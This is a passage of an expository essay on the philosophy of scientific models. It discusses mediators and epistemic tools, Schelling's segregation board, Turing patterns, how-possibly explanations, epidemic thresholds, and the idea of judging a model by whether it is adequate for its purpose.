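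### When is what a model teaches true?

A critic can grant everything so far and still object that the term "mediator" describes models without evaluating them. Physicists built the older model of superconductors from electromagnetic theory, the measured absence of resistance and a simplified idea of how electrons move. By manipulating it, they wrongly concluded that a superconductor cooled in a magnetic field would trap the field. This model fits all four parts of Morrison and Morgan's account, and nothing in those parts distinguishes it from the model that replaced it.

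Their best reply is that the grounds for trust differ from case to case, so no general account of models could supply them. A physicist trusts a corrected pendulum model because she can list the ways a real pendulum departs from the ideal one and estimate the size of each. That is a good reason, but it is unrelated to mediation as such, and it depends on the list being complete. The careful measurement of gravity at Potsdam, which became the world standard after 1906, allowed for the bending of the pendulum, yet later measurements by other methods showed that it was too high by about 14 parts in a million. Some philosophers would add that trust should also depend on what the model is used for, an idea called adequacy for purpose. An error the size of Potsdam's would matter to a national survey but not to a student with a stopwatch.

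Boumans offered a more general reply, which he called built-in justification. The builder of an economic model has to make theory, known facts and workable mathematics fit together, and most combinations fail. If she finds one that works, she has already partly tested it by building it. This argument has some merit, but the exchange-rate models that Meese and Rogoff examined had passed the same kind of test and still forecast no better than a random walk.

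### Models as epistemic tools

The philosopher Tarja Knuuttila has done most to develop the account. In *Modelling and representing* (2011), she agrees that people learn from models by building and manipulating them, but finds that Morrison and Morgan left this insight "somewhat underdeveloped". They had argued that a model must be partly independent of theory and data. She adds that it must be concrete, because nobody can manipulate something that has no physical form. Even an equation has to exist on paper or in a computer before anyone can rearrange it. She calls models epistemic tools, meaning objects that people make to gain knowledge.

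A model's form affects what people can learn from it. Knuuttila cites the historian Ursula Klein's work on the chemical formulas that Berzelius introduced in the nineteenth century. Chemists could rearrange the letters and numbers on paper almost without restriction, which let them try out many possible accounts of a substance's composition. Knuuttila also cites experiments in which people reasoned differently about the same abstract structure depending on how the experimenters presented it.

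Knuuttila therefore thinks that idealizations, the false assumptions in a model, are often a deliberate part of its design, since they narrow a question until someone can work on it. A more common view treats them as defects that scientists should remove as a field matures. But modelers often choose an assumption because it makes the mathematics convenient, and then cannot tell whether a result depends on that assumption or on the mechanism they care about. One remedy she suggests is to study the same thing with several kinds of model that have different constraints, as synthetic biologists do when they combine equations, artificial genetic circuits and living organisms.

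Knuuttila also answers the complaint about truth more directly. She objects to the view that a model gives knowledge when it represents its target accurately, because scientists have no independent view of the target to check the model against. They have data, and they often adjust the data and the model to fit each other. She therefore argues that a model's justification comes partly from the theories, facts and methods that went into it, partly from its results, and partly from how those results compare with observations and other models, and she questions whether there could be any other evidence.

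One answer is that some of this evidence should count for much more than the rest. The old model of superconductors had good ingredients and agreed with everything physicists knew before 1933, but a single new experiment outweighed all of this support. Knuuttila could accept this, because she counts comparison with experiment as part of the evidence. But she does not say how to weigh a surprising success against agreement with what was already known.

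Philosophers still disagree about how much of the older picture this replaces. Sartori, in *Representation and Artefactualism*, traces the tool view from Morrison and Morgan through Knuuttila's later papers and places it in the "antirepresentational camp". In 2011 Knuuttila said that many models depict their targets successfully and that she did not object to representation itself. She objected to treating accurate depiction as the source of everything people learn from models.

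Morgan, Morrison, Boumans and others have said that a model can literally be a measuring instrument. *Models: Measuring or Cognitive Instruments?* challenges this claim. In the pendulum case, it seems more natural to say that the silica tube and the clock take the measurement, and that the physicist uses the formula to infer the strength of gravity from the time of a swing. The distinction matters most for models used without apparatus. Unlike a thermometer reading, a temperature that the tea drinker calculates from her formula is not new evidence about the tea, even if it surprises her and leads her to check something.

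## Exploratory models and how-possibly explanations

A model that is wrong about what happens can still be right about what could happen. Scientists often build models to find this out before they have a settled target or any data to test against, and philosophers call such models exploratory. Many of them yield how-possibly explanations, which describe a way something could come about without claiming that it did come about that way. (Policy analysts also speak of exploratory modeling, but they mean running a model under a great many combinations of assumptions.)

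### Schelling's checkerboard

The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In *Models of Segregation* (1969), Schelling aimed to examine how individual incentives can lead collectively to segregation, and to clarify how much anyone can infer about people's preferences from the segregation they see. In the fuller paper, *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he wrote that his ultimate concern was segregation by color in the United States. But he set aside two of its main causes, organized discrimination and income differences, and granted that both might deserve attention before his own subject.

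Some later writers say he built the model to explain American segregation, while others say he meant to correct people who took segregation as proof of prejudice. His papers fit the second account better, although his stated aims were broader.

The model is a board with two kinds of resident and some empty squares. A resident's neighbors are the people on the eight squares around him. He wants at least a certain share of them to be of his own kind, and if they aren't, he moves to the nearest empty square where they would be. He doesn't consider what anyone else will do next.

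Suppose six X's and six O's on a four-by-four board represent people, each of whom wants at least half of their neighbors to be of their own type. Dots mark the empty squares.

```
 Start        After 4 moves    After 8 moves

X O X .          O . X X          O . X X
O X . O          O O X .          O O X X
. O X O          . O X O          . O . X
X O . X          X O . X          . O O X
```

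The residents take turns from left to right, starting with the top row. The X in the top left corner has three neighbors, only one of them an X, so it moves to the top right corner, where one of its two neighbors is an X. The O next to the vacated corner moves into it. The X in the second row was content at the start, when three of its six neighbors were X's, but now only two of five are, so it moves one square to the right. The O at the end of that row then has four X's and one O around it, so it moves too. After four more moves, everyone is content. The share of neighbors who are alike has risen from 36 to 77 percent, and five of the twelve residents have no neighbor of the other kind, whereas everyone had at least one at the start.

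Schelling played this game by hand with 138 residents on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. In the random starting arrangement, about half of a typical resident's neighbors were like him. After everyone had moved in search of at least half, the share was about four-fifths, and the number of residents with no neighbor of the other color had risen from 13 to 54. When he moved the same residents in a different order, two-thirds of them ended up with no neighbor of the other color. Yet none of them needed this much separation. Schelling pointed out that in a simpler version, with everyone living along a single line, strict alternation of the two kinds would have satisfied everybody.

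With two groups of equal size, Schelling found only slight segregation when residents wanted about a third of their neighbors to be like themselves, and striking segregation when they wanted half. In later simulations, the turning point was about a third, so the exact figure depends on details of the setup and we can learn little about real people from it. Schelling said that his samples were too small for serious generalizations and that his measurements probably had no numerical counterpart in the real world.

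In another version, each resident wanted three neighbors of his own color and did not care whether the other five squares were empty or occupied by the other color. The residents still separated, until just over 75 percent of neighbors were the same color.

### What the model refuted and what it left open

In Schelling's model, residents who would be content with an even mix still end up in a divided city. A map of a divided city therefore can't, on its own, show how strong the residents' preferences are, or that they strongly dislike living together.

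A segregated pattern can't show whose preferences are stronger either. In one run, Schelling made one group nearly twice as demanding as the other. The demanding group ended up with 2.5 like neighbors for every unlike one, and the tolerant group with 2.0. The difference is much smaller than their preferences would suggest because every white resident with a black neighbor gives a black resident a white neighbor.

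The model doesn't show what segregated Chicago or any other city. The board has no landlords, mortgage lenders or courts, so it would produce the same pattern whether or not they had divided the real city. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has absolutely nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. That may be right, but the evidence has to come from the history of American housing, because a model without landlords can't show that individual choices played no part.

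Schelling's analysis may be more useful for explaining why segregation lasts. If nobody is willing to be in too small a minority, a fully divided city stays divided because nobody will move first, whether the division came from private choices or from law. Ending legal discrimination therefore might not end segregation, though determining whether this happened in a given city again requires data.

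### Four uses of exploratory models

The philosopher Axel Gelfert distinguishes four uses of exploratory models. Such models can give a new inquiry a starting point, prove that something can work in principle, supply potential explanations, or lead scientists to reassess whether their target is suitable. He says one model can have several of these uses and that there may be others. In *Probing Possibilities* he argues that exploratory models, like toy models and minimal models, help us learn what there could be in the world as well as what there is.

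Turing patterns illustrate all four. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing asked how a nearly uniform embryo could develop spots, stripes or limbs. He proposed that two chemicals might react with each other and spread from cell to cell. Spreading usually evens things out, as it does with milk in tea, so the proposal seems unpromising.

Turing gave an example with two neighboring cells. X and Y are the amounts of the two chemicals in a cell, and reactions change them at these rates:

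rate of change of X = 5X − 6Y + 1

rate of change of Y = 6X − 7Y + 1

If X and Y both equal 1, both rates are zero. In a cell on its own, this balance is stable, and small disturbances eventually die away. Now let the chemicals leak between the cells. X flows toward the cell with less of it at 0.5 times the difference between them, and Y does the same at 4.5 times the difference. Suppose chance leaves the first cell with X = 1.06 and Y = 1.02, and the second with X = 0.94 and Y = 0.98. In the first cell, the amounts then change as follows:

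| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Leak to the second cell | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Total | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The first cell had slightly too much of both chemicals and is gaining more, while the second loses the same amounts, so the difference between them grows. Y suppresses X but leaks away nine times as readily as X does, so the cell with more X keeps losing the chemical that would have restored the balance.

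Turing's model is a proof of principle that chemicals spreading between cells can create a pattern, and anyone can check it by hand. The proof would have failed if the arithmetic were wrong or if Turing had built a difference between the cells into his equations.

Turing's model was also a starting point. He called it "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification", and he did not know which chemicals might be involved. Twenty years later Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt developed the idea into more realistic models, in which one substance promotes the production of both itself and a second, faster-spreading substance that suppresses the first.

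The model has had mixed results as a source of potential explanations. An early fruit fly embryo has seven evenly spaced stripes of gene activity, which look like a Turing pattern. But by the end of the 1980s, geneticists had found that separate stretches of DNA control individual stripes, so the fly does not make them in Turing's way. Biologists have since found better evidence for a Turing mechanism elsewhere, for example in the spacing of a mouse's toes. The fruit fly result refuted one potential explanation but did not affect the proof of principle.

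Turing patterns also led scientists to reconsider the model's target. Chemists in Bordeaux produced the first clear example in 1990, in a slab of gel rather than an embryo. Zebrafish stripes seem to come largely from interactions between pigment cells, so many biologists now look for anything that promotes itself nearby and suppresses itself farther away, not only for two diffusing chemicals. The change was reasonable because experiments on the fish suggested it. But a modeler who can change targets after every failure can protect any model from refutation, so she should be able to say what observation would rule out the new target too.

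### How-possibly explanation from Dray to Verreault-Julien

The philosopher of history William Dray introduced how-possibly explanations in 1957 while arguing against Hempel's deductive account of explanation. In Dray's example, a baseball fan listening to the radio hears that an outfielder has caught a ball high up against a twenty-foot fence. She can't see how anyone could reach it. Then she learns that the outfielder had climbed a ladder to a platform on the fence. This removes her reason for thinking that he couldn't have caught the ball, but it doesn't imply that he would, since he might have dropped it.

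The ladder was really there, and the outfielder climbed it. Later philosophers, especially those writing about biology, also used the term "how-possibly explanation" for accounts whose causes may not have been present. Many of them thought of a how-possibly explanation as an ordinary explanation that lacked evidence. If evidence confirmed it, it would become a how-actually explanation, an account of what actually caused the outcome.

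Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, argues that the two kinds differ in what they claim, not in how much evidence they have. Compare these statements:

1. A city could become segregated because its residents have mild preferences about their neighbors.
2. Chicago became segregated because its residents had mild preferences about their neighbors.

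Someone can have excellent evidence that a mechanism could produce a phenomenon even if something else produces it in a particular case. Turing's mechanism, for example, is a well-supported account of how stripes can form, but it is not how the fruit fly forms them.

Verreault-Julien treats a model as evidence for a claim of one kind or the other, not as the explanation itself. Schelling's board is some evidence for the first statement, and its strength depends on how well the conclusion holds when the rules change. To support the second, Schelling would have needed to know what Chicagoans wanted, where they moved and what stopped them from moving elsewhere.

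### Two meanings of "possible"

"Possible" can mean that nothing we know rules something out, which philosophers call epistemic possibility. It can also mean that the world allows something, whatever we know, which they call objective possibility.

Each can occur without the other. In 1930 nothing physicists knew ruled out a superconductor that would trap a magnetic field when cooled inside it, and they expected this until Meissner and Ochsenfeld's experiment. If a pure sample of such a metal always expels the field, what they expected was epistemically possible but objectively impossible. Conversely, our tea drinker knows that she made tea this morning, so it isn't epistemically possible for her that she made coffee. But she had coffee in the cupboard, so making it was objectively possible.

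Confusing the two overstates a result, because the less we know, the more is epistemically possible. In 1980 a biologist could truthfully say that, for all anyone knew, a Turing mechanism made the fruit fly's stripes. This was mostly a statement about how little anyone knew about the fly's genes. If she had said instead that fruit flies are able to make stripes this way, she would have been claiming something about flies, and she would have needed evidence that an embryo can produce chemicals with the right properties. (Climate scientists who report possible futures without probabilities have to make the same distinction.)

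The opposite confusion is also possible. Even if Schelling's model shows that mild preferences can divide a city, we can't conclude that they might have divided Chicago, because the city's records might already rule that out.

Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff argue in *Epistemic and Objective Possibility in Science* (2024) that philosophers of science know this distinction well but often fail to apply it. As a result, some of those who disagree are talking about different things.

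### Massimi's fictional and hypothetical models

Massimi's *Two Kinds of Exploratory Models* divides exploratory models by what modelers know about the thing they ask us to imagine. In fictional models, they know that it doesn't exist, while in hypothetical models, they don't know whether it does. Massimi argues that both kinds provide modal knowledge (knowledge of what is possible or necessary).

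Her example of a fictional model is the one James Clerk Maxwell published in 1861 and 1862. Maxwell imagined space filled with tiny spinning cells, separated by small particles that work like ball bearings and let neighboring cells spin in the same direction. The spinning represents a magnetic field. He then supposed that the cells are elastic, so that waves can pass through them, and calculated the waves' speed from electrical measurements. He got 193,088 miles per second, close to the 195,647 that Hippolyte Fizeau had measured for light. Maxwell concluded that light is a wave in the same medium that carries electricity and magnetism. Physicists later gave up the cells, the particles and the medium but kept his conclusion that light is electromagnetic.

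The example does not fit the category perfectly. Maxwell said he was not proposing that the rolling particles exist in nature, but he did believe there was some medium, so he regarded only part of the model as fictional, though we now regard all of it that way. The model also led him to compare two numbers that nobody had a good reason to expect to match, a success that is easier to assess than modal knowledge.

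Massimi's hypothetical models come from the search for supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Supersymmetry is the idea that every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. It has many versions, which differ in the partners' masses, and at most one version can be true. Massimi argues in *Perspectival modeling* that this is not a defect, because the main function of such models is heuristic, meaning that they guide the search. In one study, physicists on the collider's ATLAS experiment checked about 310,000 versions of a supersymmetric model with 19 adjustable parameters to see which ones the results of 22 searches had already ruled out.

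Physicists know that a version that survives is consistent with the laws and data they have, which makes it epistemically possible. But if the laws of nature have no place for supersymmetric partners, then no version was ever objectively possible, including those the collider could not exclude. Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff's criticism applies here. Massimi does require that what a modeler imagines be consistent with the laws she knows, but consistency with what we know can show only that we have not ruled something out, which is less than the phrase "modal knowledge" suggests.

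Physicists can have good reasons to work on these models even if the criticism is right. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) discusses four cases from physics, including the idea that dark matter consists of neutralinos, a kind of supersymmetric particle. The paper argues that a model without the virtues philosophers usually look for can still be worth pursuing if it is easy to test or takes a radically new approach. On this view, a model succeeds if it leads experimenters to look where nobody has looked, even if they find nothing there.

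### Are possibility results cheap?

A skilled programmer can write a model of almost anything, so it may seem that a claim of the form "this could happen" costs nothing to establish. The debate about this centers on minimal models. By these Grüne-Yanoff means models that neither resemble the real world or its features nor follow the regularities that scientists accept. He argues that we can still learn from them, and that Schelling's board shows how:

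1. A person believes that sharp segregation can arise only from strong prejudice.
2. She studies the model and finds it credible, so she accepts it as a relevant possibility.
3. In the model, sharp segregation arises without strong prejudice.
4. She therefore becomes less confident in her original belief.

On this account she has learned something about the world, because she has changed her confidence in a claim about it and had a reason to. The claims a model can undermine in this way are those about what must or cannot happen.

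In *No Learning from Minimal Models*, Fumagalli (2015) replies that defenders of this view have not said which properties of a minimal model we are supposed to learn from. He argues that we can learn about a real target from a minimal model only if we add information or assumptions about that target.

Like Schelling's model, a board on which a wind blew every X to the right and every O to the left would end up divided, even though its residents had no prejudice. But this wouldn't make anyone less confident that real segregation requires prejudice, because no such wind blows through real cities. Schelling's model is more persuasive only because we know that real people notice who their neighbors are, often care, and sometimes move. Fumagalli is therefore right that we can't learn about cities from the model alone. Calling the model credible, as Grüne-Yanoff does, seems to bring in this knowledge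 about people without mentioning it.

However, the knowledge wasn't enough by itself either. Everyone had it before 1969, and few would have guessed that residents who are content with an even mix would separate so sharply. The model showed what followed from it. Fumagalli's argument doesn't exclude this kind of learning, since he allows that we can learn from a model together with information about its target. Much of the disagreement is then about whether to credit the model or the information for what we learn, which a city planner doesn't need to settle.

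A planner does need a way to tell Schelling's model from the one with the wind. Sjölin Wirling offers a general method in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*. We often learn what one thing can do by watching a similar thing do it, as when somebody sees a cup shatter on a tile floor and knows that the cup next to it could shatter too. She suggests treating a model as a similar thing that scientists have made to watch, so that what happens in the model shows what could happen in the target. The Bordeaux gel is a strong case, because it is a real chemical system in which the pattern formed, and a checkerboard is a weaker one. Deciding which similarities are relevant is difficult, and it again requires information about the target. Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff, Rami Koskinen and Sjölin Wirling have edited a recent volume on such questions, *Modeling the Possible*.

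The value of a possibility result also depends on whether anyone believed the opposite. Turing's two-cell model surprised people who thought that diffusion always evens out differences. A model showing that a city can become segregated if its residents hate each other would be less useful, because people already expect that.

Even a surprising result has a limited effect on what we should believe about a particular case. Suppose a historian is 90 percent sure that sharp segregation is impossible without strong prejudice. To be consistent, she can give at most a 10 percent chance to any account in which Chicago became sharply segregated without it. If she lowers the 90 percent to 30 because of Schelling's model, she can give such an account any chance up to 70 percent, but whether she should choose 70 or 5 depends on the evidence about Chicago, not on the model.

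## Lists of modeling purposes and the test each requires

Whether a model is good depends on its purpose. Schelling's board, for example, can show what could divide a city, but it is useless for forecasting which city will divide. Modelers have drawn up several lists of purposes, but it is easier to agree with these lists than to say what would show that a model had failed at each purpose.

### Epstein's sixteen reasons

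Epstein gave his sixteen reasons "off the top of my head, and in no particular order", but they fall into rough groups.

Some modeling purposes concern understanding: a modeler may want to explain something, identify the main dynamics of a process, suggest an analogy between two processes, or show that something apparently simple is complex (or the reverse). Analogies are possible because very different things can obey equations of the same form, as gravity and electric attraction do. Epstein asks whether revolutions, religions and innovations spread the way diseases do. If so, researchers could borrow a well-developed theory instead of developing a new one. But unlike catching measles, joining a revolution can be a choice, so someone would still have to check the borrowed equations against real revolutions.

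Other reasons for modeling concern where research should go next. A model can guide data collection, raise new questions, test how well an accepted theory survives changes to its assumptions, or show that accepted wisdom conflicts with existing data. Epstein disputes the view that scientists first gather data and then fit a model to it. His example is Maxwell's equations, which prompted the search for radio waves. A much rougher model can also guide data collection. The tea drinker's formula was off by two degrees at minute twenty, but it correctly showed her that she should measure the cooling rate.

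Two reasons concern the limits of knowledge. A model can bound outcomes by ruling out those beyond some limit, and it can show which uncertainties matter most. Three concern decisions, where a model can offer options during a crisis, show tradeoffs or discipline a policy debate. The last three are training practitioners, educating the public and promoting a scientific habit of mind, which Epstein calls "militant ignorance" and values most. He credits this habit to the activity of modeling rather than to any particular model, so it doesn't help in judging whether a given model is good.

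Similarly, the list as a whole gives modelers no way to tell whether a model has served its purpose.

### One epidemic model under several purposes

Epstein's examples of models that are wrong but illuminating include the Kermack-McKendrick equations for epidemics. Their best-known result takes one line of algebra. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune, and let s be the share of the population that is still susceptible. If people mix evenly, each case infects R₀ × s others, so infections grow if

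R₀ × s > 1

At R₀ = 3, infections grow until two thirds of the population is immune, then shrink. For any R₀ above 1, this immunity threshold is 1 − 1/R₀. The table follows 100 cases in a large population at R₀ = 3. One round is the time each case takes to infect others.

| Share immune | People each case infects | Cases after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
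| Half | 1.5 | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Four fifths | 0.6 | 60 | 36 | 22 |

The model explains why a vaccine can protect people who never received it, an effect epidemiologists call herd immunity. It also explains why a small change in immunity can have a large effect. If 65 percent of people are immune, 100 cases grow to about 265 over twenty rounds, but if 68 percent are immune, they shrink to about 44.

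Researchers can use the same inequality to decide what to measure. Suppose a blood survey finds that 60 percent of a city is immune to a new disease, and R₀ could be 2.2 or 3.0, the values in Runge and colleagues' example. At 2.2, each case infects 0.88 others and the outbreak fades, while at 3.0, each infects 1.2 and it grows. A second blood survey would add little, so researchers should try to narrow down R₀. They don't need to know the time between one case and the next, because it affects how fast infections grow or shrink but not whether they grow.

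The inequality doesn't forecast any outbreak, however, because it contains no dates and assumes even mixing. A city can be 70 percent immune overall and still have a school where only 30 percent are, and at R₀ = 3 a case in that school could infect 2.1 others on average. People may also stay home when they are frightened, which would reduce transmission.

Nor is two thirds the share of people who will catch the disease, although it is easy to read it that way. Infections start to fall at that point, but many people are still infectious and go on infecting others. If nobody is immune at the start and nobody changes their behavior, the full equations imply that the share z who ever catch the disease satisfies

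z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

At R₀ = 3 this comes to about 94 percent. Someone who read the threshold as a forecast of the epidemic's size would be wrong about both what the model implies and what happens in a real epidemic.

Epstein points out that experts use these equations to form students' first intuitions, even though they know the equations are only approximate. The equations serve that purpose if the students can afterward explain herd immunity. Success in the classroom doesn't show that two thirds is a high enough vaccination target for a health ministry to adopt, since uneven mixing could make it too low.

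### Seven purposes and how each can fail

Researchers who simulate societies have since made a shorter list of purposes for their own field, with the risks and checks for each.

| Purpose | What the modeler claims | How it tends to fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model reliably anticipates facts she doesn't yet know | It only fits data she already had, or nobody knows when it works | Test it several times on data that are new to her, and state the conditions |
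| Explanation | The model's mechanisms could have produced a known outcome | The match needs very special settings or a hidden assumption | Use plausible mechanisms, vary the settings, and match several patterns at once |
| Description | The model records what matters about a particular case | Readers can't trace its features to evidence, or they generalize from it | Document the evidence behind it |
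| Theoretical exposition | A set of mechanisms behaves in a certain way in general | The program has a bug, or the modeler tried too few cases | Check the program, and try to refute the claim with further runs |
| Illustration | The model makes an idea clear through an example | Readers take the example as evidence about the world | See whether the idea comes across, and label the model as an illustration |
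| Analogy | The model offers a useful way of thinking about something | Someone treats it as an explanation or a forecast | There is no strict test, so say that it has no fixed link to evidence |
| Social learning | The model captures what a group of people understand together | Participants lose interest, or the most powerful take over | See whether participants understand one another better |

Only prediction, explanation and description require a definite match between the model and observations. It can be hard to decide which purpose a model serves. Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and a strategy of copying the other player's last move did well. He used the result to explain, among other things, informal truces between the trenches in the First World War. The researchers still class the tournaments as an analogy, because he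 did not match them to any measurements. They class Schelling's board as an illustration.

Their main rule is that anyone who reuses a model for a new purpose has to justify it again for that purpose. Changes that improve a model for one purpose can make it worse for another. A modeler who adjusts her model until it explains last winter's epidemic may also fit accidents, such as a storm that closed the schools for a week, and the model may then forecast next winter's epidemic less accurately.

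Some modelers in southern France followed this rule. They had built a simulation for role-playing games in which farmers dealt with pine trees spreading into their pastures. The farmers then asked to use it to plan how to manage their real land. The modelers had not designed it for that, so they made a new version with a finer map.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book for the Club of Rome, shows what can happen when a model's purpose is unclear. Donella Meadows and her co-authors presented a simulation of the world economy and population in which delayed feedback could lead to collapse. They wrote that their graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year and that the model was ready to be "of some use to decision-makers", but did not make clear what use. Many readers took the model for a forecast and criticized it as one.

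The researchers also warn that when a model only partly serves several purposes, its modeler can avoid having it judged on any of them. For example, an epidemic model might fit last winter's cases but never have been tested on new data, contain a mechanism few doctors believe in, and have led to an interesting meeting with city officials. The modeler can answer a critic's questions about forecasts by talking about the mechanism, and questions about the mechanism by mentioning the meeting. For the same reason, the researchers prefer to call models tools rather than "mediators," Morrison and Morgan's term, which they find too vague for anyone to judge whether a model serves its purpose.

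### Parker's conditions for adequacy

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2024) notes in *Model Evaluation* that what people mean by a model's quality affects what they have to examine. Someone who cares only about how accurately a model represents its target can just compare the two. On the view Parker defends, a model is adequate for a purpose if a certain kind of user, applying it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose.

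Her examples include a program that forecasts how high a hurricane will push the sea. It is adequate for warning the coast if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it under normal conditions and following their usual procedure, will very likely be right about whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. The same program might be inadequate during a power cut, or for forecasters who feed it cruder data. A model can also be inadequate because of its users' limits, as when a set of equations is accurate but too complicated for anyone to see the explanation in it.

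Parker also distinguishes this kind of reliability from success on a single occasion. A model that gives one correct answer was adequate on that occasion but may not be on the next.

It is often hard to find out whether a model is adequate. An assessor can't always grade its parts separately, because a large error in one part may be harmless if another part reliably cancels it. Direct testing may also be impossible, as when a program meant to track the radioactive cloud from a nuclear reactor leak has to be checked before any leak happens. Scientists can test the program on other materials in other places, but they learn less from a good result if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills.

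Climate scientists already judge models by purpose to some extent. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they excluded some models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

The philosopher Joel Katzav doubts that this standard is usable for climate models, because scientists often can't tell whether a model will predict long-term changes to within a stated margin. He would instead ask whether a model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that we have no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that her view already covers his proposal, because revealing possibilities is one of the purposes a model can have, and one that is easier to assess.

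Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises a newer objection about who decides the purpose. Using an example from research on microbes, she argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard when one group generates data and another uses them. She is writing about models of data, but others can use any published model for purposes its builder never considered. The builder can then only say what the model was tested for, and the new users have to assess whether it suits their own purposes.

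### What a bad model is good for

In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) asked what analysts can legitimately do when their only model is one they can't trust. He worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and most of his examples are military. He called a model bad if it seems realistic enough to the analyst but conflicts with some data, is grossly implausible in some respect, or has no good data for or against it. He thought most combat simulations were bad in this sense.

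Several of his six uses ask little or nothing of the model's accuracy:

- **Bookkeeping.** A repair-scheduling program for the Air Force also displayed where all the broken parts were, and interest in the program gave people a reason to improve their records.
- **Running part of an automatic system.** Engineers who use a traffic model to control freeway on-ramps can judge it by how well the traffic flows.
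- **Selling an idea.** An architect's scale model can win over a client, though nobody could live in it.
- **Training.** Some simulators for train drivers show zebra stripes in the side windows in place of telegraph poles, because flickering poles distract the trainees.

A more demanding use of a model is to argue from an easier case. In a combat simulation called JANUS, weapons work as advertised and nothing breaks down by bad luck. If a new weapon does poorly even under those conditions, the Army has a reason to reject it, because a real battle would be harder on it. A good result gives the Army no reason yet to buy the weapon. The argument works only if the analyst can show, from evidence outside the model, which way the model errs.

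Finally, a bad model can be an aid to thinking, but Hodges insists that it can only suggest ideas, and people have to look elsewhere to find out whether those ideas are true. He imagines paying his 15-year-old nephew to fill in the numbers on blank briefing charts. The researchers would look for a plausible explanation for each set of numbers and discard the sets they couldn't explain. This would cost a fraction of what a combat model does and leave them in the same logical position as if the model had produced the numbers.

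Hodges allows that a model containing some real knowledge should suggest better ideas than a teenager's guesses. But he says modelers often adjust a combat simulation until its output looks reasonable, so less of the output comes from knowledge than it appears. He judges a model used this way by how many good ideas it yields for the money.

### Running many models to compare decisions

In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992), also at RAND, proposed a more ambitious use for models that nobody can validate. He reasoned that if no test can show which model is right, analysts have no reason to rely on only one. They can run many versions with different assumptions and look for conclusions that hold in all the plausible ones. Each run is then an experiment on a model, not a forecast, and the study produces an argument. Bankes compared the computer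 to a blackboard, which helps people work through an argument but gives them no reason to believe it.

Robert Lempert and others at RAND built on this idea in a method called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Southern California water agency used it. The agency's 2005 plan had ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and other factors. They counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate.

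The plan failed in nearly 120 cases, mainly when three conditions occurred together: precipitation fell by 10 percent or more, seepage into the aquifers dropped by at least 3 percent, and the climate affected imported water more than expected. When the analysts kept the plan's early steps but added a review every five years, the failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version with these reviews, more recycling and more water stored for dry years, which failed in 25 cases.

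These figures are useful for comparing plans and seeing which conditions to watch. They do not mean that the original plan had a 60 percent chance of failing, because nobody had said how likely each case was.

The method can also show that a conclusion depends on a single assumption. In 2007, when Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal terrorism insurance program, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the program would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND analysts varied this and 16 other inputs, and found that almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

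The analysts gave up forecasting, but their models still had to be right about what follows from each set of assumptions. The COVID-19 hub's models were overconfident even in weeks when their assumptions roughly held. All 200 water cases came from one computer model, so an error in how it simulated aquifers refilling could have distorted every one. A plan may also fail under conditions nobody thought to include. Bankes admits that analysts can't run every plausible model and must use judgment to choose which to try.

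Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still says the method is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions. A fair test would therefore measure whether people who use it make better decisions than people who don't, which is harder than asking users whether they found it helpful.

### Purposes claimed after a forecast fails

Models can serve many legitimate purposes, so a modeler whose forecast has failed can nearly always find another one that her model served. She can say that it gave people insight or started a useful conversation.

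An early dispute at RAND shows the problem with giving only "insight" as a model's purpose. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a fleet on a two-month voyage to take them back. Everyone knew which forces would fight, and skeptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to predict the war with the combat simulations. The modelers declined, saying that the simulations existed to provide insight. The skeptics questioned how useful insight could be if it came from models whose predictions nobody could trust. The modelers did state their purpose before the fighting started, but it couldn't be tested, since no outcome of the war could have shown that the simulations hadn't provided insight.

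A modeler who wants credit for a purpose other than prediction should state in advance what the model is for, who should use it and under what conditions, what they should not use it for, and what result would count as failure. Suppose an epidemiologist publishes the threshold model in September to help the city choose between a second blood survey and a study of R₀. She writes that nobody should plan hospital beds with it, and that it will have failed if the city pays for the recommended option and is still no closer to knowing whether infections will grow. If the winter peak is far higher than anyone expected, she can fairly reply that the model was never a forecast. If she had promised only "insights into epidemic dynamics", nobody could tell whether that reply was just an excuse.

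She has to present the model in a way that matches the purpose she declared. If she puts a date for the peak in the headline and the disclaimer in an appendix, people will plan around the date, and it is fair to judge the model as a forecast.

Parker advises modelers to consider an easier purpose when the evidence that a model is adequate for a harder one is weak. This advice is sound if the modeler follows it before people rely on the model. If she follows it only after a forecast has failed, the model may still be adequate for the easier purpose, but it was not adequate for the purpose people used it for.

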